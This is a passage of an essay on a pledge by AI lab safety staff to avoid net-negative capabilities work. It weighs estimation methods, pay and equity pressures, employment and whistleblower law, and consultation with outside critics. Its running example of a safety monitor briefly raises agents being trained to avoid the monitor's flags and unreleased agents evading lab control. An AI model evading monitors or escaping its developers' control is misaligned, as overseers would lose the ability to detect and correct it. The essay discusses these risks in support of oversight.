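The other model comes from an earlier dispute about whether safety researchers should worry about capability externalities at all. It estimates the harm from the externalities as a fraction of the safety benefit, by multiplying three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of all AI researchers, perhaps 1 to 10 percent.
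- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The model's author guessed 10 percent.
- C is how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety by a month. The author guessed 10.

The product is between 1 and 10 percent, and after further corrections the author settled on about 1 percent. On that view, externalities matter little when choosing a safety project. The author knew that others put B much higher, at 100 or even 1,000 percent. With B at the top of that range, the externality at least equals the benefit.

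The guesses for A and C also imply an exchange rate. If safety researchers are 1 percent of the total, a month of one person's work advances safety by a proportion 100 times as large as it would advance capabilities. Dividing by 10, because a month of faster capabilities is ten times as bad as a month of faster safety is good, gives a rate of 10 to 1. If safety researchers are 10 percent of the total, the rate is 1 to 1. The monitor passes at 10 to 1 and fails badly at 1 to 1, so the result depends on a guess about how many people count as safety researchers.

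The 20-to-1 guess is hard to square with leogao's low opinion of lab safety work. If both were right, the average project would have to be more than 95 percent capabilities work, or do some other kind of harm. Leogao seems more likely to reject the exchange rate, or to think that much of the supposed safety benefit isn't real. A project with no real benefit fails at any exchange rate. The person who proposed the A, B and C model suspected that most people who call safety work net negative really believe it doesn't deliver safety, and thought they should argue about that instead. A signer with limited time should therefore probably check first whether the benefit is real.

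### Correcting an optimistic estimate

The researcher's +4 combines several guesses, so she should not take it literally. Holden Karnofsky explained why in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), written for charity donors. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with the same problem by treating every beer as if it already had ten average reviews, so a handful of top marks hardly moved a new beer's rating.

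For estimates without a count of reviews, GiveWell proposed a formula, and had its implications written up by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. It combines the estimate with what one would have expected of such a project before looking at it, which statisticians call the prior. If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then:

corrected mean = (m × e² + x × s²) / (s² + e²)

Here m is the average value of projects of this kind, and s is the standard deviation of those values, which measures how widely they vary. The raw estimate is x, and e is the standard deviation of its error. The larger e is, the closer the corrected mean is to m.

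To apply this to the monitor, suppose that lab safety projects average −1, in line with leogao's opinion, with a standard deviation of 3. The researcher's estimate is +4, and its error has a standard deviation of 4. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The corrected mean is (−1 × 16 + 4 × 9)/25 = 0.8. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2.4, which gives the project about a 63 percent chance of being positive.

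That assumes her estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If people in her position typically overrate their projects by 3, she should enter +1 instead of +4, and the corrected mean drops to −0.28.

| Case | Estimate used | Error | Corrected mean | Chance of being positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As first estimated | +4 | 4 | 0.8 | 63% |
| Same, less 3 for optimism | +1 | 4 | −0.28 | 45% |
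| Same as first, with half the error | +4 | 2 | 2.46 | 93% |
| Same as first, if projects average +1 | +4 | 4 | 2.08 | 81% |

One of leogao's supporters preferred a rule that leans toward refusal because of this kind of optimism, which the supporter guessed had already produced a community that does more harm than good. In this example, a correction of 3 points is enough to change acceptance to refusal. A researcher could estimate her own correction by comparing what she expected of her finished projects with their results, though few people keep the necessary records.

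The last row of the table shows how much depends on the prior. Someone who thinks well of lab safety work will accept the monitor with some confidence, while someone who shares leogao's view will hesitate, even if they agree about everything in the project itself. GiveWell warned that priors are hard to justify formally. BeerAdvocate knows the average rating of its beers, but it had no formal reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews instead of one or a hundred. A lab researcher has to decide whether to compare her project with all lab safety work, her own team's work or other monitors, and she doesn't know the average for any of them.

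The formula also discounts large claims that have little support. Safety researchers may argue that even a small chance of success is worth a great deal because their work could help to prevent human extinction, and the error in such an estimate tends to be about as large as the estimate. With the same invented average and spread, an estimate of +9 with an error of 9 has a corrected mean of zero, and one of +20 with an error of 20 has a corrected mean of about −0.5. As the estimate and its error grow together, the corrected mean moves towards the value of the average project, which is harmful in this example.

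### How sure a signer should be

The pledge limits staff to net-positive projects but doesn't specify how sure they must be that a project qualifies. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who also posts as william s, proposes a demanding standard in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). He would forbid anyone to impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". He also wants independent people to review the case for going ahead, which should examine costs as rigorously as benefits and leave a wide margin for error. Benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, he wrote, but 10 times might be.

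In the discussion under *Principles for the AGI Race*, a commenter objected that a tenfold margin would cripple even responsible developers. In the commenter's example, an American project has an 8 percent chance of causing an AI takeover and a more reckless Chinese one has a 50 percent chance. The rule would stop the American project even though it is about six times safer. Saunders conceded that he did not really endorse the tenfold margin for risks of that kind. He suggested that he wanted something more like a "95% chance of being net-positive", after allowing for one's own bias. He remained suspicious of deciding to go ahead when harms and benefits exactly balance.

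The monitor falls well short of that standard. With an error of 4, it would need a raw estimate of about +12.7 to have a 95 percent chance of being positive, or +15.7 if the researcher inflates her estimates by 3. In the invented lab, about 37 percent of projects do more good than harm, but only about 3 in 1,000 would get an estimate as high as +12.7. A signer who applied the standard to rough estimates would refuse almost every project, including most of the good ones.

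If better evidence halves the researcher's error to 2, she needs a raw estimate of only +4.4, and about 1 project in 15 would pass. She may therefore learn more about a borderline project from a month spent on a small pilot study than from any argument about its potential. Saunders ranks evidence that an AI system is safe on a scale from mathematical proof down to "vibes". An argument that nobody independent has examined is second from the bottom, and most private estimates of a project's value would rank about there too.

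Saunders was writing about decisions that could lead to disaster, such as whether to release a model that its developer rates a critical risk. He worried more about the harm from acting than the harm from not acting, which makes sense when a mistake is permanent. Most research projects are less dangerous, and refusing them has downsides too. The A, B and C model estimates that avoiding 30 percent of safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as doing 30 percent less safety work, partly because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics. For something like the monitor, a better than even chance of being net positive, after an honest correction, seems enough. The 95 percent standard suits irreversible steps, such as publishing a method that also makes models more capable.

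### Good enough or the best available

Another commenter thought leogao had set the wrong test, arguing that refusing capabilities work is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a large impact. The commenter proposed that signers instead take a project only if it is "close to the maximum possible impact I could make", counting capability externalities.

Unlike leogao's wording, this one accounts for the possibility that a slightly net-positive project wastes the time of somebody who could do much better. Suppose the researcher could spend the same months on a modest study that she estimates at +2 with an error of only 1. After correction, the study is worth 1.7 and the monitor 0.8. Both pass leogao's test, but under the rival wording she would choose the study.

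She would get this right only if she made the correction, because the monitor looks twice as good on the raw estimates. Anyone who picks the highest estimate from a list tends to pick one that is too high, a problem called the optimizer's curse. This happens even when each estimate is unbiased, as Luke Muehlhauser explains in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If ten projects are all worth zero and each estimate has an error of 4, the highest estimate will be about +6 on average. Muehlhauser and Karnofsky both recommend the kind of correction used above. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) doubts that the correction is as straightforward as Muehlhauser suggests, and the difficulty of finding a prior for lab projects supports that doubt.

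The rival wording therefore relies more on a signer's judgement than leogao's does, and it drops the flat refusal of capabilities work that protects signers when their judgement fails. It also suits people who can choose among many projects, which most safety staff can't. Signers could sensibly compromise by using leogao's test to decide what to refuse and the rival test to choose among the remaining projects.

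### How funders screen dangerous biology

Biologists also do research that is meant to protect people but could harm them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, published *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, which explains how funders can screen such research before they pay for it. The guidance applies to proposals that have already passed a review of their scientific merit, and it has three steps.

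The first is a quick screen. The funder asks whether laboratory work would involve a pathogen known to be able to cause an epidemic, an attempt to make a biological agent more harmful, or an agent whose potential to spread is unknown. If the answer to all three is no, the proposal goes through only the usual checks.

A yes to any question leads to a detailed assessment of how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The funder then asks whether a safer experiment could yield much the same information, and whether the same money could bring the same public health benefit in another way. The research should go ahead only if the applicants can show that they will work safely, that they have minimised the remaining risk, that substantial public health benefits are likely soon and will be shared fairly, and that no safer research could achieve the same ends.

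In the third step, the funder checks the laboratory's safety standards, whether a qualified biosafety officer has approved the work, and how the researchers will handle sensitive results. The researchers must also have a plan to pause the work and notify the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous.

The funder makes the decision and can consult safety committees, public health authorities or people living near the site. An employee applying leogao's test, by contrast, is both the applicant and the reviewer. She can't demand information from other teams, and there is no agreed list of dangerous kinds of AI project to check hers against. Most importantly, she can't withhold the money as a funder can, so if she refuses a project, it may just go to a colleague.

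She can still borrow some of the method. She could screen projects quickly and reserve the full procedure for those that change how a model is trained, that a product team has asked for, or that she plans to publish. She could also use NTI's question about safer alternatives. The safety team might learn nearly as much from the monitor if its flags went only to them and not to the engineers who improve the agents. That would reduce the externality without giving up the project, an option that is easy to overlook under leogao's simple choice between working on a project and refusing it.

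### Whether the test invites excuses

A commenter replying to leogao said the pledge gives signers a further incentive for motivated reasoning, or arguing towards a conclusion they already want. A signer who wants to do a project without breaking the pledge has to believe the project is good, whereas someone who hasn't signed can admit that it is probably harmful and do it anyway. Better estimates won't remove this incentive. The commenter thought this drawback was probably smaller than the pledge's benefits.

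The procedure could even make this worse, because it gives a motivated signer several numbers to adjust. If her estimate for the monitor comes out negative, she can decide that lab projects are better on average than she had assumed, or that her estimates are less inflated than other people's. Either change looks reasonable by itself, and the result will look more rigorous than a hunch.

The best defence is for signers to settle those numbers before they have a project they want to take. They could write down the average, the exchange rate and the allowance for optimism once a year, then use them for every project until the next review. Having somebody else check the estimates would also help, which is partly what the pledge's fourth item is for.

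A signer can also look at her record of accepting and refusing projects. In the invented lab, about 29 percent of projects would pass an honest test that required a better than even chance of doing good. If managers assigned projects at random, five in a row would pass about once in 500 times. Real assignments aren't random, and a careful person may have joined an unusually good team. But a signer who agrees with leogao about the average project and has never refused a project probably hasn't been applying the test.

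The last step, writing down what would reverse the decision, makes it harder to change the criteria later. Saunders similarly advises labs that are racing one another to write down the conditions under which they would stop, and to have a plan for stopping. For the monitor, the researcher might write that she will leave the project if the lab starts training agents to avoid its flags, if managers cut back human checks before anyone has measured how many false reports the monitor misses, or if a pilot study shows that it catches little except ordinary coding errors. She should put a date beside each condition, because otherwise she may never go back to check.

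## Resisting promotion, pay and status

In the monitor example, the researcher made every estimate herself, and her employer would like her to build the monitor. The third item of the pledge concerns that kind of pressure. It commits signers to resist the pull of promotion and respect, but adds no new prohibitions. Its value depends on how strong the incentives are and whether people notice when they give in to them.

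### Work that managers can see

An engineer who makes a model better at programming can show a manager a higher test score and, a few months later, paying customers. A researcher whose monitor prevents a disaster has much less to show, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Safety staff who want recognition therefore have a reason to prefer projects with a visible product, such as a safeguard that lets a launch go ahead on schedule. Such a safeguard may well be valuable, but a poor one takes less time to build, and a manager who sees only that the launch went ahead can't easily tell it from a good one.

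It is hard to say how far promotion at the labs follows this pattern, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to publish their criteria. Both give most researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", so advancement probably means more equity, a team to lead or more computing power for experiments. Google, which owns DeepMind, introduced a company-wide review system in 2022 that grades employees by their "impact". A safety result could count as impact, depending on the grader. Nobody seems to have compared how quickly safety and capabilities staff rise at any of the three companies. leogao wrote only that capabilities work "might be" the easier path, and william s earned his promotion at OpenAI through safety research.

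### What staff stand to gain

The evidence on pay is much better. A large part of pay is equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Staff earn it in instalments, a process called vesting, and normally lose any unvested equity when they leave. OpenAI's equity pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 and totalled about 46 percent of the company's revenue (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). A Wall Street Journal analysis cited by TechSpot put that average at 34 times the typical figure for 18 other large technology companies before they listed their shares.

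Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an initial offering at $83 each. At that price, the shares tied to staff options and stock units were worth $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Most employees have far less than the average, because early employees hold so much. Up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million, according to an estimate in Cameron (2026), *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. That suggests a typical stake is nearer $10 million.

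The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second. That fall cost the average employee about $4.7 million on paper, more than ten years of the base salary that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers in August. A safety researcher whose findings delay a release could now cost a colleague more than either of them earns in salary, and she knows this without being told.

The listing also makes some people freer to refuse. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. Someone with $10 million in vested stock could have raised about $1 million on the first day, enough before tax to live on $100,000 a year for ten years. A recent recruit whose equity is mostly unvested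 could not raise nearly as much and would lose a great deal by leaving. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) describes a schedule that releases further shares in steps over the next year, so even long-serving staff will have much of their wealth tied to the share price for a while.

OpenAI's employees are still waiting for the company to go public. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told them that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Three weeks later Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that it wouldn't rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Staff have a reason to stay on good terms with the company until it lists, and a delay prolongs this. OpenAI has loosened its hold on new recruits in one respect, by ending the initial wait before any of their equity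 vests (Walker, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). Google DeepMind pays staff partly in shares of its parent company, Alphabet, which has been public since 2004, so they have no listing to wait for. News about one model also matters less to Alphabet's share price, because the company owns a search engine as well.

Anthropic's leaders seem worried about the effect of so much money. According to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), the company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted answering that they would be unhappy. But some applicants pay more than $4,000 for coaching, so a good answer may show only that the candidate prepared.

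### How small concessions add up

Few managers would order a safety researcher to switch to capabilities work. In a forum discussion about whether a careers site should advertise jobs at OpenAI, one commenter doubted that the company would ever do this to a committed safety employee. The commenter expected something more gradual, and compared it to talking with someone who stands too close. If you back away, they move closer again, until you have to fight, leave or accept the distance they want. An employer can do the same to many people at once by getting them to stop asking how much a project is expected to help safety and ask instead, "am I sure this will never be helpful to safety?"

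Almost no project fails the second test. Suppose the researcher builds her monitor so that only the safety team sees its flags. The product team then asks for a weekly summary, which seems harmless and might lead to fixes. Next, the engineers want examples of false reports so they can reproduce them. A few months later, they ask her to improve the monitor's accuracy so they can use it as a reward in training. She would probably have turned down this last request if it had come first. But by now it is a small step from what she already does, and refusing would disappoint colleagues who have been grateful for her help.

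The sociologist Diane Vaughan used "normalization of deviance" to describe how NASA came to accept damage to the seals on its booster rockets in the years before the Challenger disaster of 1986. Each flight that returned safely made the damage look more acceptable. At an AI lab, colleagues' respect can have a similar effect. A newcomer learns which worries are reasonable from the people she admires, and if they have stopped objecting to something, she starts to feel naive for objecting. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described an atmosphere "of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it safe.

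Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. If he is right, promotion and wealth don't stop people from believing that AI is dangerous, though they may still affect what people do about it. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

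The same forum commenter asked how many times an entry-level engineer will get to say no before the company fires him. In the invented lab from the monitor example, about 29 percent of projects pass an honest test, so a signer who received projects at random would refuse for the third time by the fourth or fifth project. A new recruit probably wouldn't last long at that rate. leogao has lasted five years, but he writes of "opportunities" he didn't take, which suggests that he had more choice than a junior engineer who is assigned a project.

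### What a refusal risks in law

US law gives such an engineer little protection. In every state except Montana, employment is "at will" by default, which means an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking a law or regulation. But training a more capable model is generally legal, so this protection usually wouldn't cover a signer who declined to help.

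California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only the report. If an employee warned the authorities about a model and then refused to work on it, the employer could still dismiss them for refusing, but would have to show that the warning was not the real reason.

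Refusing as a group may not be safer than refusing alone. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, but it generally doesn't protect people who stay at work on full pay while refusing part of the job. Their complaint would also have to concern their own conditions, and the danger of AI to the world may not qualify. This is a problem for the version of the stoppage in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* where staff turn up but do only safety work.

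British law matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Employees there must follow lawful and reasonable instructions that fall within their contracts, and repeated refusal can be grounds for dismissal if the employer follows a fair procedure. Ordinary protection against unfair dismissal begins after two years' service, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. From the first day of employment, the law protects whistleblowers and people who take appropriate steps to protect themselves or others from a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. A researcher who thinks a model may contribute to a catastrophe years from now would struggle to call the danger imminent.

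British employees could also invoke the Equality Act 2010, which forbids discrimination over philosophical beliefs. In 2009 an appeal tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change could count as a philosophical belief, and a sincere conviction that frontier AI endangers humanity might too. Even then, the employer could argue that it had a legitimate reason to require the work and had acted proportionately.

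Many lab employees also depend on their employer for the right to stay in the country. A worker in the US on an H-1B visa who loses a job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Established researchers can reduce most of these risks by negotiating before they join, while the lab is competing for them, and getting a contract that lists the kinds of work they will not do. New graduates seldom have enough bargaining power to do this.

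### The OpenAI exit agreements

Until May 2024, staff who left OpenAI could also lose equity that had already vested. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that the company asked leavers to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise it for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all of this equity, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result.

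Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. According to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he hadn't known about the provision and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Vox then obtained company documents with provisions for taking back equity. Altman, the chief strategy officer and the former head of personnel had signed some of them, according to Gizmodo. Some leavers had only a week to decide whether to sign their agreements. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely, but somebody at the company had written the threat and others had used it to get people to sign.

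OpenAI backed down within days. It wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop the non-disparagement terms from its standard departure papers and would not enforce them, except in agreements where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Piper later said she was quite confident OpenAI had widely retracted the contract.

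The threat influenced people even though OpenAI never carried it out. Departing employees had to decide what to sign without knowing that the company would back down, and current staff who heard about the terms would have had a reason to avoid any dispute that might end with them leaving. The settlement secured only vested equity, so an OpenAI employee who refuses work and loses their job still loses their unvested equity, as at most technology companies.

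### Believing what one needs to believe

Incentives can change what safety staff believe, as well as whether they act on their beliefs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes how this happened to him. For a long time he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe, because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find solutions in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning, because he believed whatever would let him carry on with research he loved. It ended when ChatGPT's release showed him that the field was much further along than he had assumed.

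This is one man's recollection, in a letter meant to persuade others to leave the labs, and people who change their minds may judge their former selves too harshly. The forum commenter tells a similar story about a friend who had thought hard about working at OpenAI and concluded it was good for alignment. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at the concerns they had dismissed while working there.

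Experiments on bargaining show the same tendency. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave 94 pairs of students the papers from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately predicted what a judge had awarded, with a small cash bonus for accuracy. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Delay cost both sides money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's figure decided the payment.

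All the pairs read the same evidence, but half learned which side they were on before reading it and half learned afterwards. In a later experiment with the same case, the researchers asked some participants to list the weaknesses of their own side before negotiating.

| What participants did | Average gap between the two sides' predictions | Pairs that failed to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned their side before reading | about $18,600 | 28% |
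| Learned their side after reading | about $6,900 | 6% |
| Later experiment: no special instructions | about $21,800 | 35% |
| Later experiment: listed their own side's weaknesses | about $4,700 | 4% |

The students who knew their side from the start evidently interpreted the evidence in that side's favour. They had a financial reason to predict accurately, so they were probably not just posturing. Safety staff are in a similar position, since they generally see the best evidence about a lab's conduct after they have joined it and started earning its shares. The comparison is loose, because the students played for a few dollars in a dispute with an obvious opponent. The experiment can't show how much larger the bias becomes when millions are at stake.

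The same researchers also tried telling participants about the bias, but this did nothing to bring the two sides' predictions closer, apparently because people expected their opponents to be biased and didn't apply the warning to themselves. leogao's third item begins "i am aware", and awareness may do just as little for people who sign the pledge. The pledge would probably work better if it required signers to write down the best case against their current project before deciding whether to continue. They could also judge a proposed project as if a rival lab were doing it, which is about as close as an employee can come to reading the papers before learning which side she is on.

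### Burning the money

One commenter wanted to remove the financial incentive by having signers promise to "burn basically everything you earn over ~$100k", and thought no other kind of promise would make it much easier to resist pressure inside a lab. Burning the money here means giving it to a random, ineffective charity. The signer must not care about the charity, because otherwise she would still have a reason to want the money.

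Suppose the researcher earns $1.9 million a year, mostly in equity, and a promotion to a product team would add $500,000. Ordinarily she would keep the raise, less tax. If she has promised to burn everything above $100,000, the promotion leaves her no richer. If she has instead promised to give the excess to an AI safety group she admires, the raise could bring the group up to $500,000 more a year, perhaps enough to employ two more people. She can then tell herself that turning down the promotion would be selfish. She might also count the donation as a benefit when she judges whether her project is net positive, and so accept harmful work because it pays well.

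Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give 80 percent of their equity to philanthropic causes. The donations may do good, but each founder would still keep about $4 billion at the offer price and have a reason to want the $16 billion to be donated to grow.

Burning is sound in principle, but it has practical problems. First, a signer can change her mind. To bind herself, she would have to hand the money over in advance, and companies don't usually allow staff to transfer equity before it vests. Unvested equity is also her strongest tie to the job. Until it vests, she has only a private resolution, which she will be most tempted to abandon when she receives the money.

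Burning the money also destroys savings that staff could live on if they were dismissed for refusing work. An engineer in San Francisco who lives on $100,000 a year and has no savings may fear dismissal more than a colleague who kept $1 million from the share sale. She would do better to set aside two or three years' living expenses before burning the rest.

Burning income leaves other incentives in place. A promotion still brings a team, computing power and the respect of colleagues even if the employee gives the salary away, though the commenter thought that burning it would greatly reduce the attraction of status as well as money. Bengio attributes his failure to see the danger to love of the work, not pay. The people most willing to burn their income are presumably those whom money influences least.

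For most safety staff, the full proposal costs too much for what it achieves, because it would largely waste millions of dollars that could do some good. A signer could keep much of the benefit by promising to burn only the increase in pay that comes from a promotion or a change of project after signing. She would then gain no money by drifting towards better-paid work. But she could still lose her existing job, so the promise would help her more in declining a promotion than in refusing a direct order.

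## Staying in contact with critics outside the labs

A signer can keep the first three items of the pledge without talking to anyone. She decides what counts as capabilities work, estimates what each project is worth, and judges whether money or respect has swayed her, so she may never find out if her judgement slips. leogao added the fourth item so that people with no stake in the lab would hear the signer's reasons.

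A safety researcher's colleagues will catch some of her mistakes, but they own shares in the same company and answer to the same managers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that almost everyone believes they influence other people more than other people influence them. They can't all be right, because the total influence given must equal the total received. A researcher who joins a company of several thousand people to change its culture should expect it to influence her more than she influences it.

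Secrecy adds to the problem, even where nobody is getting rich. One safety researcher joined a non-public project at the research non-profit MIRI at age 23, and later called this "a really risky thing to do for your epistemics", meaning your ability to judge what is true. MIRI knew about the risk and made some effort to reduce it.

Executives can also ignore warnings that stay inside a company. According to a New York Times report of September 2026, OpenAI staff warned executives that the company wasn't supervising its model tests closely enough, but the executives dismissed the warning to avoid delaying releases (summarised in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An outside critic could have asked the employees what they planned to do next, but couldn't have overruled the executives.

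### What makes a critic useful

The critic has to know the field. In the monitor example, a friend in another profession might notice that the researcher sounds defensive, but only someone who understands training would know to ask who else at the lab can read the monitor's flags and whether those flags might end up being used as a reward signal.

Independent critics are harder to find than leogao's wording suggests, because a critic can meet his condition of not working at a frontier lab and still have reasons to favor one. Of the 18 writers and advisers behind *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI. This doesn't show that the report is biased, but anyone who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason to soften their criticism of it. Donations can have the same effect. Anthropic's founders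 have promised most of their equity to philanthropy, and if AI safety groups receive some of it, those groups' staff will have an interest in the company's success.

The meetings also need fixed dates. When the product team asked for a weekly summary of the monitor's flags, the request seemed too small for the researcher to call anyone about. A critic who saw her in January and again in July would hear in one conversation about the summary, the examples of false reports and the request to use the monitor in training.

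### A conversation every six months

lovkush, who blogs about AI safety, suggested something like this to a capabilities researcher from Anthropic at a house party. A friend of the blogger had just told the researcher that people who work for frontier labs are committing an evil act. lovkush admits to an "extremely shaky" memory of what followed, so the account is useful mainly for the objections it records.

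lovkush first proposed that lab researchers publish their red lines, the things an AI model, the company or its leaders might do that would make them leave. The researcher expected this to become a box-ticking exercise, with people copying a standard statement that had no consequences. lovkush then suggested that they post a short notice every six months to say that they had reflected on the risks and benefits of their job and had decided to stay or leave. They could copy that too, but lovkush thought that most people wouldn't post it unless they had actually done the reflecting. Red lines seemed less reliable because someone might publish them honestly and change their mind later.

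The idea then became a private conversation every six months, in which the researcher would explore their views with lovkush or somebody else. The researcher thought this sounded like an inquisition, with a crowd of AI safety people challenging them. lovkush replied that it would be one to one and on the researcher's terms, that the researcher could leave at any point, and that lovkush would try to understand rather than convert them. The researcher began to ask how lovkush would feel about a similar discussion of big things every six months, but stopped because both could see that it would be useful.

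lovkush concluded that the researcher had no good reason left to refuse, and that part of them believed they shouldn't be working at Anthropic. That is a lot to infer from an unfinished question. The two did not exchange contact details, and lovkush doubts that the conversations will happen.

The box-ticking objection is fair to public statements but weaker against a conversation, because a listener can ask follow-up questions. lovkush's answer to the inquisition objection has a drawback. A listener who only tries to understand, on terms the researcher sets, may never criticise anything, and the purpose of leogao's item is criticism. A signer could keep the conversations private but make them somewhat less gentle. For example, the critic could keep notes and begin each meeting with the conditions under which the signer last said she would stop. The researcher in the monitor example had already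 written down such conditions, with dates, so the critic would only have to read them back to her.

### What staff may tell an outsider

Lab staff sign confidentiality agreements, which typically cover unreleased models, unpublished results and training methods. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad agreements such as these "block us from voicing our concerns". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower law was little help to them because it protects people who report illegal conduct, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

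The companies have since relaxed some of their rules. In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which included a hotline for anonymous reports. The same month, Anthropic promised in its safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. But permission to criticise a company doesn't include permission to reveal its secrets, so an employee may be free to call a launch reckless but not to cite the test result that shows it.

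California's SB 53 overrides confidentiality agreements only for disclosures to certain recipients. It protects "covered employees", the staff responsible for managing critical safety risks. According to the text on FindLaw, a lab may not stop them from reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the state's frontier AI rules to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

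The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. In FindLaw's text of the definitions, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. An employee who had foreseen OpenAI's accidental breach of Hugging Face would have had to judge whether the damage could reach $1 billion.

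LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, though a court may have to decide exactly who qualifies. Any employee, covered or not, can report a violation of the law to the government, including a materially misleading statement by a large lab about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law doesn't protect contractors, and it doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even when the danger is imminent. The state can fine a lab only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages.

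Large labs must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with directors every quarter. LawAI thinks the companies could probably identify who made a report.

Newer laws differ mainly in whom an employee may tell. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds state agencies. It also bars retaliation for disclosing a violation of the act in good faith, without specifying to whom. According to a guide for lab staff by METR (2026), it may therefore protect someone who goes to the press. New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Staff whose contracts fall under EU law can rely on the EU's whistleblowing directive. US Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect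 reports of any substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. It was still a bill in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called it the strongest proposal.

None of these laws gives an employee a clear right to share a lab's secrets with a private critic, even an expert one. The table shows roughly what the researcher with the monitor could discuss, and with whom, if she works in California and counts as a covered employee.

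| What she wants to discuss | With a private critic | With the attorney general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether monitors in general give managers false reassurance | Yes, using published research | Yes, but there is nothing to report |
| Her theory of impact, in outline | Yes, if it reveals nothing confidential | Yes, but there is nothing to report |
| The monitor's unpublished miss rate | No, unless the lab agrees | Protected only if it points to a catastrophic risk or a violation |
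| Managers have dropped human checks that the lab's published safety framework promises | No, if the change is confidential | Protected, as a violation |
| Unreleased agents have started to evade the lab's control | No | Protected, if she reasonably believes that the danger reaches the legal threshold |

Anthropic's staff have had another reason to be cautious since the company's shares began trading in November. If a researcher tells a friend that a safety finding will delay a model, and the friend sells shares before the news is out, both could face an insider trading case.

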